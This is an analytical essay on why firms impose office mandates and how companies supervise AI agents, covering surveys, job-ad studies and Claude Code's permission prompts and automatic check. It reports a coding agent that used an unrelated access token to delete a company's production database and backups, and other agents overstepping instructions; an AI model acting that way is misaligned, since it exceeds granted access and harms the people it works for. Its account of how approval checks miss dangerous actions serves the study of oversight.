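Few firms seem to organize office attendance to help employees coordinate in person. In September 2026 Emanuel and Harrington surveyed 1,835 college-educated US workers. On their latest day in the office, 70.6% had a teammate working elsewhere, half had no meeting with all the participants in the room, and 37% joined at least one video meeting whose participants were all in the same office. At one Fortune 500 company, four in ten employees belonged to a team based in a single office, down from eight in ten before the pandemic.

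A manager in Denver cannot watch, or meet face to face with, an employee who commutes to an office in Dallas. Mandates that cover such employees fit poorly with both executives' argument that meeting in person is valuable and the idea that managers want to watch people work. These firms may have written one rule for everybody without checking whether it suited their teams. A chief executive who wanted visible obedience, or a full headquarters, would have less reason to mind that employees and their managers were in different offices.

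Some evidence suggests that executives used mandates to shift blame for poor results. Firms issued mandates after their shares performed poorly, and did so less often when institutional investors owned more of the shares. Ding and Ma expected these investors to see through excuses, but such investors might also restrain a chief executive who wanted control. Researchers could test the blame explanation better by comparing what executives told investors about remote work before and after bad results.

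The difficulty of training and coordinating staff remotely is enough to explain mandates of two or three days a week, even if firms schedule those days badly. It explains five-day mandates less well, particularly where staff are experienced and a hybrid schedule was already working. In those cases the chief executive's preferences probably matter most, and they could plausibly reflect a wish for power or status. They could also plausibly reflect a sincere belief that people work better in the office, which chief executives have had little reason to test because there has been no clear evidence against it in profits or share prices.

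## Whether firms that resist remote work also resist AI

If managers order staff back to the office because they dislike work they can't see, we might expect them to be slow to adopt AI as well. Some simple comparisons of younger and older firms point that way. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries and found that about 70% of firms use AI, with younger firms particularly likely to do so. Aksoy and colleagues found that employees work from home almost twice as often at firms founded after 2015 as at firms founded before 1990.

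Older firms therefore seem to lag on both remote work and AI. This might be because of cautious managers, old computer systems, or the industries that older firms belong to. Schubert (2026) tests the link more directly in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, examining whether firms that hired more remote staff during the pandemic later hired more people to work with generative AI, and whether firms with return-to-office mandates behaved differently.

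### Job ads and local competition for staff

Schubert used a database of nearly all online job ads in the United States from January 2010 to September 2024, leaving out part-time jobs, internships and staffing agencies. For each of 87,032 firms, Schubert calculated the share of ads that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and the first nine months of 2022. The outcome was the share of ads that mentioned generative AI tools or skills in the year to September 2024. At the average firm, the share of remote ads rose from 1.3% in 2019 to 6.0% in the pandemic period. Only 0.09% of the average firm's ads mentioned generative AI, and 3.6% of firms mentioned it at all.

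A simple comparison of these two shares could mislead, because AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do at home. Technical writers, for example, rank near the top for both. Some firms are also keener on new technology in general. Schubert therefore used local competition for staff, which gives some firms a reason to offer more remote work regardless of their attitude to AI.

An insurer whose employees could mostly work from home has to offer remote work in a city full of other office employers, or lose staff to those that do. A similar insurer in a city of factories and hospitals can hold out. A factory can't offer much remote work in either city. Schubert therefore multiplied two figures from 2019: how suitable for home working the jobs in a firm's local labour markets were, and how suitable the firm's own jobs were. Schubert used the product as what economists call an instrument,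 and controlled for each figure separately so that the estimate relies on the combination of outside pressure and the firm's ability to respond to it.

Across firms, a 10-percentage-point rise in remote hiring increased the share of job ads mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points. Schubert then compared occupations within the same firm, to control for firms' general enthusiasm for technology, and found a 0.7-point increase.

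These effects are too large to apply to every firm. At the average firm, where 6% of ads were remote, remote work would account for 0.24 percentage points of AI hiring, well over twice the actual total of 0.09%. The estimate probably describes firms that responded especially strongly to local competition, or partly reflects other characteristics of those firms.

When Schubert used long local commutes in place of competition from other employers, the results across firms were similar, and the estimate within firms was larger but less precise. Excluding San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle made little difference. Excluding technology firms halved the estimate across firms but barely changed the one within firms. The instrument did not predict how firms' hiring for AI skills had changed between 2017 and 2019, as it might have done if it were picking out firms already moving towards new technology.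 In an April 2025 draft of *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2025), the estimates were 0.6 and 2.2 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Without the instrument, firms whose remote hiring share was 10 percentage points higher had an AI hiring share only 0.035 points higher. Schubert infers that firms that chose remote work freely were otherwise less inclined to adopt generative AI. This would be surprising if some managers were open to both and others reluctant about both. But the weak correlation might also come from noisy data. The median firm posted only 30 ads in the final year, so one or two remote ads could change its remote share by several points.

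### How remote work could lead to AI

Schubert's explanation is that firms climb an "organizational technology ladder", in which adopting one technology makes the next one easier to adopt. Firms that went further with remote work hired more computer staff and asked more often for skills in data management and machine learning. They also hired more managers, perhaps because remote staff are harder to supervise. Among firms whose work was equally suited to generative AI, those that already had more of these technical and managerial skills adopted it more.

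Executives' statements to investors support this. Schubert used a language model to classify transcripts of earnings calls and checked samples by hand. Executives mentioned data infrastructure in more than a quarter of their discussions of investments to support remote work, and cloud and remote-access systems in 16%. In the calls that showed a firm had adopted generative AI, executives credited the firm's existing data infrastructure in 44% and its earlier work in machine learning or analytics in 47%.

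A firm that resisted remote work could fall behind on AI without resisting AI, because it would have had less reason to build the systems and hire the people that AI later required. An outsider might blame its managers' attachment to control when the real obstacle was poor data.

The paper also contains a model that gives a second reason for remote firms to adopt AI. Remote work strengthens the case for AI if

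Δc + g × ρ × D > g × r.

Here Δc is the set-up cost that a firm avoids because it already built some of the systems for remote work, and g is how much of a job AI would take over. The term ρ is the harm that distance does to coordination, D is how much the work depends on good decisions, and r is the extra output from working at home, for example because people work during the time they save on commuting. When AI takes over a task that someone did remotely, the firm loses r on that task but avoids the coordination loss.

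For example, suppose AI could take over a fifth of a job. Working from home adds 10% to output, poor coordination (ρ × D) takes away 5%, and the existing systems save the firm the equivalent of 2% of output. Having gone remote then improves the case for AI by 1% of output (2% + 0.2 × (5% − 10%)). If poor coordination takes away 15% instead, the improvement is 3%. In this model, a firm that loses more output to poor coordination in remote work has more to gain from automating that work.

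### What firms with mandates did

Schubert tested this prediction by treating a return-to-office mandate as a sign that a firm found remote work unproductive. The mandate data came from Flex Index, a website that collects companies' attendance rules from the public. An additional 10 percentage points of remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of ads mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points at firms without a known mandate and by 1.0 points at firms with one.

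Schubert suggests that firms reluctant to allow remote work automate to escape the costs of distance. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, whom the paper uses as an example, reportedly told staff that remote work "slows down decision-making". If managers at these firms had disliked AI as another form of unseen work, they would probably have made less use of the systems and skills that remote work had left them, which is the opposite of what the paper found.

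However, a desire for control could produce the same result. An executive who wants control might prefer software to staff working out of sight because software, like numerical control, follows instructions from the office. The same motive would then explain both the mandate and the AI hiring. Schubert assumes that firms override their employees' wishes only when they see substantial harm in remote work, but the evidence on which firms issued mandates is consistent with other motives. The result is therefore evidence against the forecast that managers will treat AI like telework, but it doesn't rule out a desire for control.

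The comparison of occupations within firms also raises a difficulty for Schubert's reading. If firms with mandates were using AI to replace remote work that was going badly, their extra AI hiring should be concentrated in remote jobs. Yet the effect within firms was almost the same with and without a mandate. Schubert takes this to mean that firms with mandates invested in AI across the whole company. A chief executive who likes company-wide orders could produce the same pattern by telling all employees to return to the office and to use AI.

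The 2025 draft gave more support to the idea that firms adopt AI because they struggle to manage remote workers. Schubert found then that remote work led to less AI adoption at firms that hired for more leadership skills, which could mean that good managers made automation less necessary. In the 2026 version, he classifies firms by their hiring in 2019 instead of 2022, and finds a larger effect of remote work on AI adoption at firms with more managerial capacity. This suggests that well-managed firms find new technology easier to adopt.

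The mandate result also depends on a broad definition. A firm counts as having a mandate if it requires any time in the office, so one day a week is treated the same as five. Roughly 800 firms, fewer than 1% of the total, meet this definition. Schubert counted every firm missing from Flex Index as having no mandate, even though some may require full-time attendance.

Firm size could explain part of the difference. Schubert identified firms with mandates by matching Flex Index to a financial database, which would tend to select large companies, and Flynn and colleagues found that larger firms were more likely to require office work. Large firms can also more easily afford specialists who turn remote-work systems into AI projects. Schubert's main controls include industry, education requirements and earlier technology hiring, but not firm size.

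The order of events is uncertain too. Schubert collected the attendance policies in March 2025, about five months after the last job ads, so some firms may have adopted AI before they issued a mandate. The 2025 draft suggests why AI might lead to a mandate. If AI takes over the more routine tasks, the remaining tasks need more guidance from colleagues, so being in the office becomes more valuable. The draft also found that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the firms most exposed to generative AI reduced the remote share of their hiring by about 19% relative to similar firms. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* presents this finding as a warning to remote workers, but the finding could equally describe firms that adopted AI first and then wanted people back in the office.

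The estimates measure how strongly AI hiring responded to remote hiring, so even if they are right, firms with mandates did not necessarily adopt more AI overall. By these figures, a firm with a mandate and 2% remote hiring would have gained 0.2 points of AI hiring from its remote hiring, while a firm with no mandate and 10% remote hiring would have gained 0.4. A firm that refused remote work even during the pandemic contributes little to this comparison, so the managers most averse to work they can't see may barely affect the result. Schubert calls the result "suggestive evidence" and does not claim that mandates cause AI adoption.

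Job ads also can't show how much firms let AI do on its own. A bank could advertise for hundreds of people with AI skills and still require someone to approve every output, while another firm could let AI act unsupervised without mentioning it in an ad. The data also end in September 2024, before AI agents spread, when people mostly used generative AI by asking for a draft or an answer and reading it. A manager could welcome that use and still refuse to let an agent work alone for hours, so companies' 2026 rules for agents are better evidence on autonomy.

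### Robots and the managers they replaced

Generative AI that helps staff write or program does not replace their managers. Industrial robots are a harder test of managers' willingness to adopt technology, because robots can leave managers with less to do.

Dixon (2020), in *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, measured robot purchases by Canadian firms using customs records from 1996 to 2017, which capture most purchases because Canada makes very few robots. Dixon linked these records to tax files on 168,729 firms for 2000 to 2015, and to a government survey of 3,981 workplaces for 2001 to 2006 that counted managers separately from other staff.

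Firms that invested in robots employed more people but fewer managers. Doubling a firm's stock of robots was associated with an estimated 1% more employees and 5% fewer managers. By 2006, workplaces that had adopted robots had 53% as many managers as in 2001, compared with 95% at other workplaces. More managers left the workplaces with robots, fewer joined, and those who remained supervised more people.

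Dixon found no sign in the survey that firms had bought robots as part of a plan to cut management, which would have meant that the robots did not cause the cuts. Employers that invested in robots attached more importance than others to improving quality, but not to reducing labour costs. Lynn Wu, a co-author of the research, told Knowledge at Wharton that robots reduce human error, so work needs less close monitoring, and that technology can generate the reports managers used to prepare.

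These firms kept control over production. *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021), the published version of the research, reports that robot investment was also associated with better measurement of performance and more pay based on individual results. In the terms of labour process theory, the owners replaced some of the supervisors' personal control with technical control. Robots reduced middle managers' authority but probably gave the owners a clearer view of the work.

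Dixon also found that as firms invested in robots, the choice of production technology tended to pass from managers to owners or corporate headquarters, while decisions about training passed to non-managerial employees. This fits the earlier argument that resistance matters most when the person who stands to lose also makes the decision. But the study doesn't establish why the choice of technology moved up. Owners may have taken it over to get robots past reluctant managers, or may have wanted to approve such large purchases themselves. The survey data also combine supervisors with senior managers, who might have had opposite views of the robots.

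The study also cannot count the robot purchases that managers blocked, because those left no customs record. Blocking them may not have protected anyone's job for long. Wu said the job losses in the data came from firms that did not adopt robots, became less competitive and had to lay people off.

Managers' interest in keeping their jobs is a poor predictor of whether these technologies spread. Many American managers opposed remote work, even though it led firms to hire more managers. Canadian firms bought robots, even though this reduced the number of managers. Managers may not have foreseen either effect, or may have cared more about seeing the work than about how many managers the firm employed. The Canadian evidence suggests that middle managers' objections will delay the adoption of AI agents mainly in firms that let them decide. Owners and headquarters are likely to be more willing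 to adopt agents, as long as the agents' work is at least as easy to measure as that of the people they replace.

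## Company rules for AI agents in 2026

Several surveys in 2026 asked executives how much their companies let AI agents do without approval. Most come from consultancies and software companies, which profit when executives worry that they are deploying AI agents faster than they can control them. An executive may also know the company's written policy better than its practice.

### How much companies let agents do alone

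The largest change appears in a survey by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI. *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reports that the share of companies that had identified high-risk uses in which AI may not decide alone rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter. The result, released in October, covers only the technology sector, where every company surveyed had deployed agents. The previous wave, *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (KPMG, 2026), polled 100 US leaders at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. If the October wave was about as large, chance could move either figure by eight or nine points, far too little to explain a 45-point rise, though a different mix of respondents could explain some of it.

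Such bans are less common among large companies in general. KPMG found that 49% had defined prohibited uses in the third quarter of 2026, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that another KPMG survey found 43%. Technology companies may have deployed agents first and written the rules afterwards. The question also doesn't distinguish between a company that bars one use and one that bars fifty.

Outside the prohibited uses, most supervision seems fairly loose. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) asked 204 US leaders at large companies in April and May how they would limit the risks of agents over the next 6 to 12 months. The most popular approach, at 52%, was a human in the loop who "validates outputs but does not oversee each agentic action or decision". This is closer to Friedman's responsible autonomy than to direct control, since the agent works unsupervised and a person judges the result.

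Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys in which the technology news site VentureBeat asked whether agents may change production systems, the live systems that a business and its customers use, based on automated tests alone. Among organizations with autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, only 32% already allowed it, and only for some low-risk agents or changes. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

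Managers are unlikely to have become twice as fond of control in a month. The two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of readers, with only 140 respondents in August, so part of the change may come from who answered. August's respondents included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but support fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%. Bad experiences might have made companies more cautious. Of the respondents whose organizations test AI before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed its tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers.

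In both months, people with the final say over purchases were more willing than respondents overall to let agents release software without review. This is weak evidence against a control motive, because the person who buys AI for a company often isn't the one who approves its software releases, and so may not be giving up any control of their own.

Records of use are better evidence than executives' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic published data on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about a fifth of sessions, and experienced users in more than two fifths. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from approving steps to watching the work. However, they were mostly supervising their own tasks and benefited directly from the agent's speed. A manager who benefits less from that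 speed might be more willing to slow the work down by requiring approvals.

### Whether the rules follow stakes or rank

On paper, companies restrict AI agents more when the stakes are higher, as we would expect if their motive were safety. They prohibit agents from acting autonomously in uses they call high-risk, and companies that let agents release software start with low-risk changes. KPMG surveyed 130 leaders in the last quarter of 2025, and 60% did not let agents access sensitive data without human oversight.

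KPMG's spring 2026 surveys also asked what leads a company to override an AI output. Respondents could give more than one answer.

| Reason for overriding an AI output | Large US companies | Large US technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| It conflicts with law or regulation | 47% | 51% |
| Its confidence or quality score is too low | 43% | 45% |
| It exceeds a set risk threshold | 29% | 40% |
| It differs from business judgement | 29% | 29% |
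| No formal criteria, decided case by case | 33% | 23% |

A company can write down the first three reasons in advance, and an auditor can check whether staff followed them. The other two leave the decision to whoever has authority. That person may well be right to overrule the machine, but unless the company compares overrides with later outcomes, it can't tell good judgement from a wish to keep control of the decision.

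Someone also has to decide which uses are high-risk, and a manager who wants to keep control of a decision can call it risky. Mistakes in hiring, pay and large purchases can do real harm, but control over these decisions also gives managers much of their authority. A better comparison would use decisions with similar stakes. For example, a company might let an agent pay a customer a $5,000 refund but require a director's approval before the agent moves $5,000 between two internal budgets. The refund is harder to get back, so this rule would protect the director's authority more than the company's money. None of these surveys has enough detail on who approves what to identify such rules.

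Attitudes to agents depend on the agent's rank. Workday, which sells personnel software and a system for managing agents, surveyed 2,950 business leaders and software specialists in 2025. It found that 75% were comfortable working alongside agents, but only 30% were comfortable having one as a manager. A dislike of errors does not fully explain the gap, because an agent could be equally reliable in both roles, although a manager's mistakes can hurt an employee more than a colleague's can. Only 24% were comfortable with agents working in the background without anyone knowing. This may reflect a dislike of secrecy, since a person could accept an agent that needs no approval and still want to know that it is running.

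Neither motive explains the results of another survey well. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a poll of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by Oxford Economics and EY, another accounting and consulting firm. In 41% of their organizations, agents could make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% of organizations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. An organization that put safety first would want to be able to recover from problems before it delegated important decisions. Managers who wanted to keep control would be unlikely to give those decisions to unmonitored agents. Haste explains the gap better, though the other 94% includes organizations that monitor some of their agents.

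EY (2026) adds that organizations with the full set of controls were more likely to report greater savings. EY advises companies on such controls, so it has an interest in this result. The controls also may not have caused the savings, since well-run organizations might have both.

Written rules may also have little effect on what agents can do. Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, cites a report by Delinea, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems. In that report, 99.7% of IT and security leaders said they had a formal policy on agents' access to data, but companies often did not use technical controls to enforce these policies. An agent with the wrong permissions can then do what the policy forbids.

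### An operator who could not check the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) shows more precisely which decisions a person keeps in one small project. An operator with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a platform that handled scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice and helped its staff take notes. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

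The operator described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan. The agent wrote the code and ran it through automated tests. A second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed the code. The operator tried the result on a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached the production system without her approval. The coding agents did not have permission to access production data. The operator also decided which lessons the agents would carry into later sessions. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question separately.

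She therefore delegated the writing and much of the checking, but kept the decisions with lasting consequences. A safety motive predicts this pattern, while managerial control explains it less well because she was approving the work of software agents, not of other employees. She may still have enjoyed having the final say, as many participants in the decision-right experiments did.

Her approval could catch only the problems she could see. She could tell that a scheduling page did not work, but not whether a backup was usable. For that she relied on automated monitors, several of which checked that intermediate steps had happened but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 100 checks should have run, 20 did not, and 76 of the other 80 passed, such a report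 would show a pass rate of 95%. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She recreated known faults to see whether the tests would detect them. Planting faults to measure a human reviewer's detection rate works the same way. Ferris and Bonilla later compared her checks with four outside sources of security requirements that she had not consulted, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. She would have had little reason to test the tests if she had wanted only the appearance of control.

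This is one project, and Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the workflow reduced defects. The agents that reviewed the code also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote it, so they may have missed the same errors.

Even trained programmers may have to give up reading every line of code. Ferris and Bonilla cite research by Lyu and colleagues in which one participant said that a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. A manager who requires line-by-line approval at that volume will either lose most of the speed the agents add or approve code that nobody has read.

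### What people who are not managers want to delegate

People can want to stay involved in a task for reasons other than managing others. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each participant considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

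People wanted to delegate more in communication and travel, and less in physical health, mental health and professional work. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task. They wanted less if they worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no separate difference once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for the other factors.

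A fear of errors could explain the caution about health and the concern about trust, but not the concern about fulfilment. People might want to write their own songs even if AI would write better ones. Some executives may be reluctant to delegate for the same reason, but we couldn't learn this from a survey that covers only whether they keep a human in the loop.

Participants who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. In 48.0% of usable answers, they wanted it to carry out the task or take an action itself, and in 66.2% they wanted it to help them or work alongside them, with many answers including both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for a person, though the question did not ask about approval and some participants may have taken it for granted. Participants were also thinking about their own affairs, whereas a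 manager who refuses to delegate to an agent decides for the company, and often for staff who would prefer to use it.

### Errors and running costs

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. The deletion took seconds and also destroyed the backups stored in the same volume. Cases like this give managers a safety reason to require human approval of an agent's actions, even if they don't want control for its own sake.

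But there were other ways to prevent the damage. The token could have lacked permission to delete data, PocketOS could have kept recent backups elsewhere, or the hosting provider could have delayed the deletion. None of these measures depends on an attentive reviewer or requires anyone to approve the agent's ordinary work. A company that cared about safety would probably adopt them first. If it instead required a manager to approve every change and left the token as it was, a wish for control, or for someone to blame, would better explain the rule.

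Companies also limit agents because of their running costs. Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026) reports that nearly half of the business leaders in a global KPMG survey said they had scaled back agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. Other companies lack people who can supervise agents. In the KPMG survey of large US companies, 43% named human oversight skills as one of the biggest challenges in deploying agents, as did 67% of the technology companies. A company short of capable reviewers may deploy agents slowly even if its managers would gladly hand over the work.

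### Legal duties, liability and insurance

Conflict with the law was the most common reason for overriding an AI output, but few laws yet require a person to approve what an agent does. Blake writes that EU rules make human accountability compulsory in decisions about credit and hiring. The AI Act will require human oversight of many systems used for such decisions, but not until 2 December 2027. Companies that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duty applies to the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Ordinary software development is not on the list, so the duty would not normally require anyone to approve a coding agent's work. The EU's data protection rules already restrict fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

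The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of those rules. British law used to let machines alone make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if the decision was necessary for a contract, another law authorized it or the person had given explicit consent. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let companies automate most such decisions, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain on decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. These rules apply unless a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, so a signature alone does not exempt a company.

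This change could help researchers separate legal reasons for review from other reasons. Suppose a British lender receives 10,000 applications a year and 200 applicants contest the result. If the old law was its only reason for having staff review every application, it can now review only those 200. A lender that keeps reviewing all of them must have another reason, such as a high error rate or managers who want to keep the decision. Researchers could compare British lenders with lenders in the EU, where the law did not change in this way.

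Companies can be liable for an AI system's mistakes even where no law requires oversight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Insurance may not cover such losses. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using standard wording from Verisk, which supplies forms to the industry.

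In the earlier model of an approval step, a $2 review prevented an average of $5 of damage per decision when each error cost $1,000. If the company pays only $300 for each error and customers bear the rest, review saves the company $1.50, less than the review costs, so the company has a financial reason to drop it. If a court would make the company pay the full $1,000 and no insurer would cover it, review is worth keeping. Liability can therefore lead a company to supervise agents for safety even if its managers care only about profit.

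### Speed of deployment and the effect of competition

Large companies are adopting agents far faster than telework spread in the decades before the pandemic. Blake reports that 62% of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue were deploying or developing agents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 53% in the second. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies of this size were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

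Companies also don't always supervise the AI agents they deploy. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. More than half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in approval and control. Companies have mostly been quicker to let agents do the work leading up to consequential changes, such as software releases, than to remove final approval of those changes.

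At smaller companies, the share scaling up agents stayed at 22%. This is weak evidence against the control explanation. A small company's boss often owns much of it, and so loses more money than a hired manager would by rejecting a profitable technology. If managers' private benefits were the main obstacle, small companies should be adopting agents faster. But small companies also have less money and fewer specialists, and some owners may value control more than any hired manager does.

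Competition makes it more expensive for a manager to keep control of decisions. In the earlier example, a manager bore 7.5 cents of the cost of each unnecessary review and kept the review because being asked was worth 10 cents to the manager. If rivals that use agents respond faster and take customers, the slow review might cost the company $4 per decision instead of $1.50. The manager's share would then be 20 cents, so giving up the review would be the better choice. Owners will also notice departing customers more easily than a missed saving.

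The same pressure can lead companies to drop reviews that work. Dropping a review saves time immediately, but the serious error it would have caught may come years later, after the manager has moved to another job. Some executives are already under pressure to show that their staff use AI. When KPMG asked leaders whether they would consider rewarding employees for using as many tokens (the units of text by which companies measure and pay for AI use) as possible, some said they would. Such a reward encourages employees to give agents more work whether or not anyone can check it.

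The fall in VentureBeat's figures between July and August suggests that competition does not push every company towards less supervision. Competition also has little effect on public agencies, monopolies and internal departments whose customers cannot go elsewhere. If managers keep approving agents' work mainly for the authority it gives them, the practice should last longest there.

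## Approving a coding agent's actions one by one

Surveys of company rules show how often executives want a person to approve an AI agent's actions, but not whether that person notices dangerous ones. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, provides more direct evidence. Until August 2026, it asked most users by default to approve its actions one at a time. Anthropic changed the default after a study in which people approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

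### From permission prompts to an automatic check

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that under the old default, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval for every file change and shell command. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, which might list some files or delete a database. Because users had to review each proposed action, they couldn't start a large task and walk away.

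The text of a command often reveals little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it lets the agent execute whatever code the script contains. Weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports the paper studied. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effects clear.

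Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, gives most of these decisions to a second AI model. Rules written by the user or the company apply first. Claude Code then reads files and edits the current project without asking, since the user can review those edits later. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the second model, which blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

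When the automatic check blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or their company had already chosen another setting.

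The check also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' sessions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model detected the danger but misclassified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic warned users not to substitute the check for careful human review of critical systems.

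### The planted command

For its controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

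The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the check and a person would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, so they did little to make up for its mistakes.

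The share of dangerous commands that people refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check stayed equally effective throughout.

In the earlier model of an approval step, 1% of decisions contain a $1,000 error and each review costs $2. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors prevents an average loss of $1.36 per decision, and one who catches 5% prevents 50 cents, so neither is worth the cost. Answering a prompt costs much less than $2, but dangerous commands are probably also much rarer than one in a hundred.

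The study may make human review look worse than it is. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, and an automatic check may catch an obviously dangerous command more easily than one that does harm only in context, such as deleting a folder that a colleague still needs. Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, and any check can score well by blocking too much. The fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence of fatigue only if the vendor chose at random when to show the command. Otherwise, the rate may have fallen because people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

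On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Real users could also have a detection rate several times higher than 13.6% and still fall well short of the automatic check.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

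Other research also finds that people approve actions they should refuse. In an experiment by Yan, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached. Outside firms that Anthropic commissioned to test the automatic check reported generally good results. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the check still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation.

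### How users treat prompts on real work

Anthropic reports that users outside the study approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate is weak evidence of how carefully they read the prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who read every prompt perfectly would need to reject only 0.1% of them for safety. Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands.

Users' settings are better evidence that many had stopped reviewing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which comes close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed altogether. Some of those users may have been working sensibly, since Anthropic recommends the bypass for isolated computers where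 an agent can do little damage.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Knowing about incidents evidently doesn't guarantee careful review, although heavy users may simply have heard of more of them.

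Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants looked at an action depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time they had and what the action could do. The researchers warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. An agent that stops asking after ten approvals could therefore be relying on approvals the user gave without really considering them.

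### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes a course of work before it edits anything. The user can accept the plan or tell the agent what to change.

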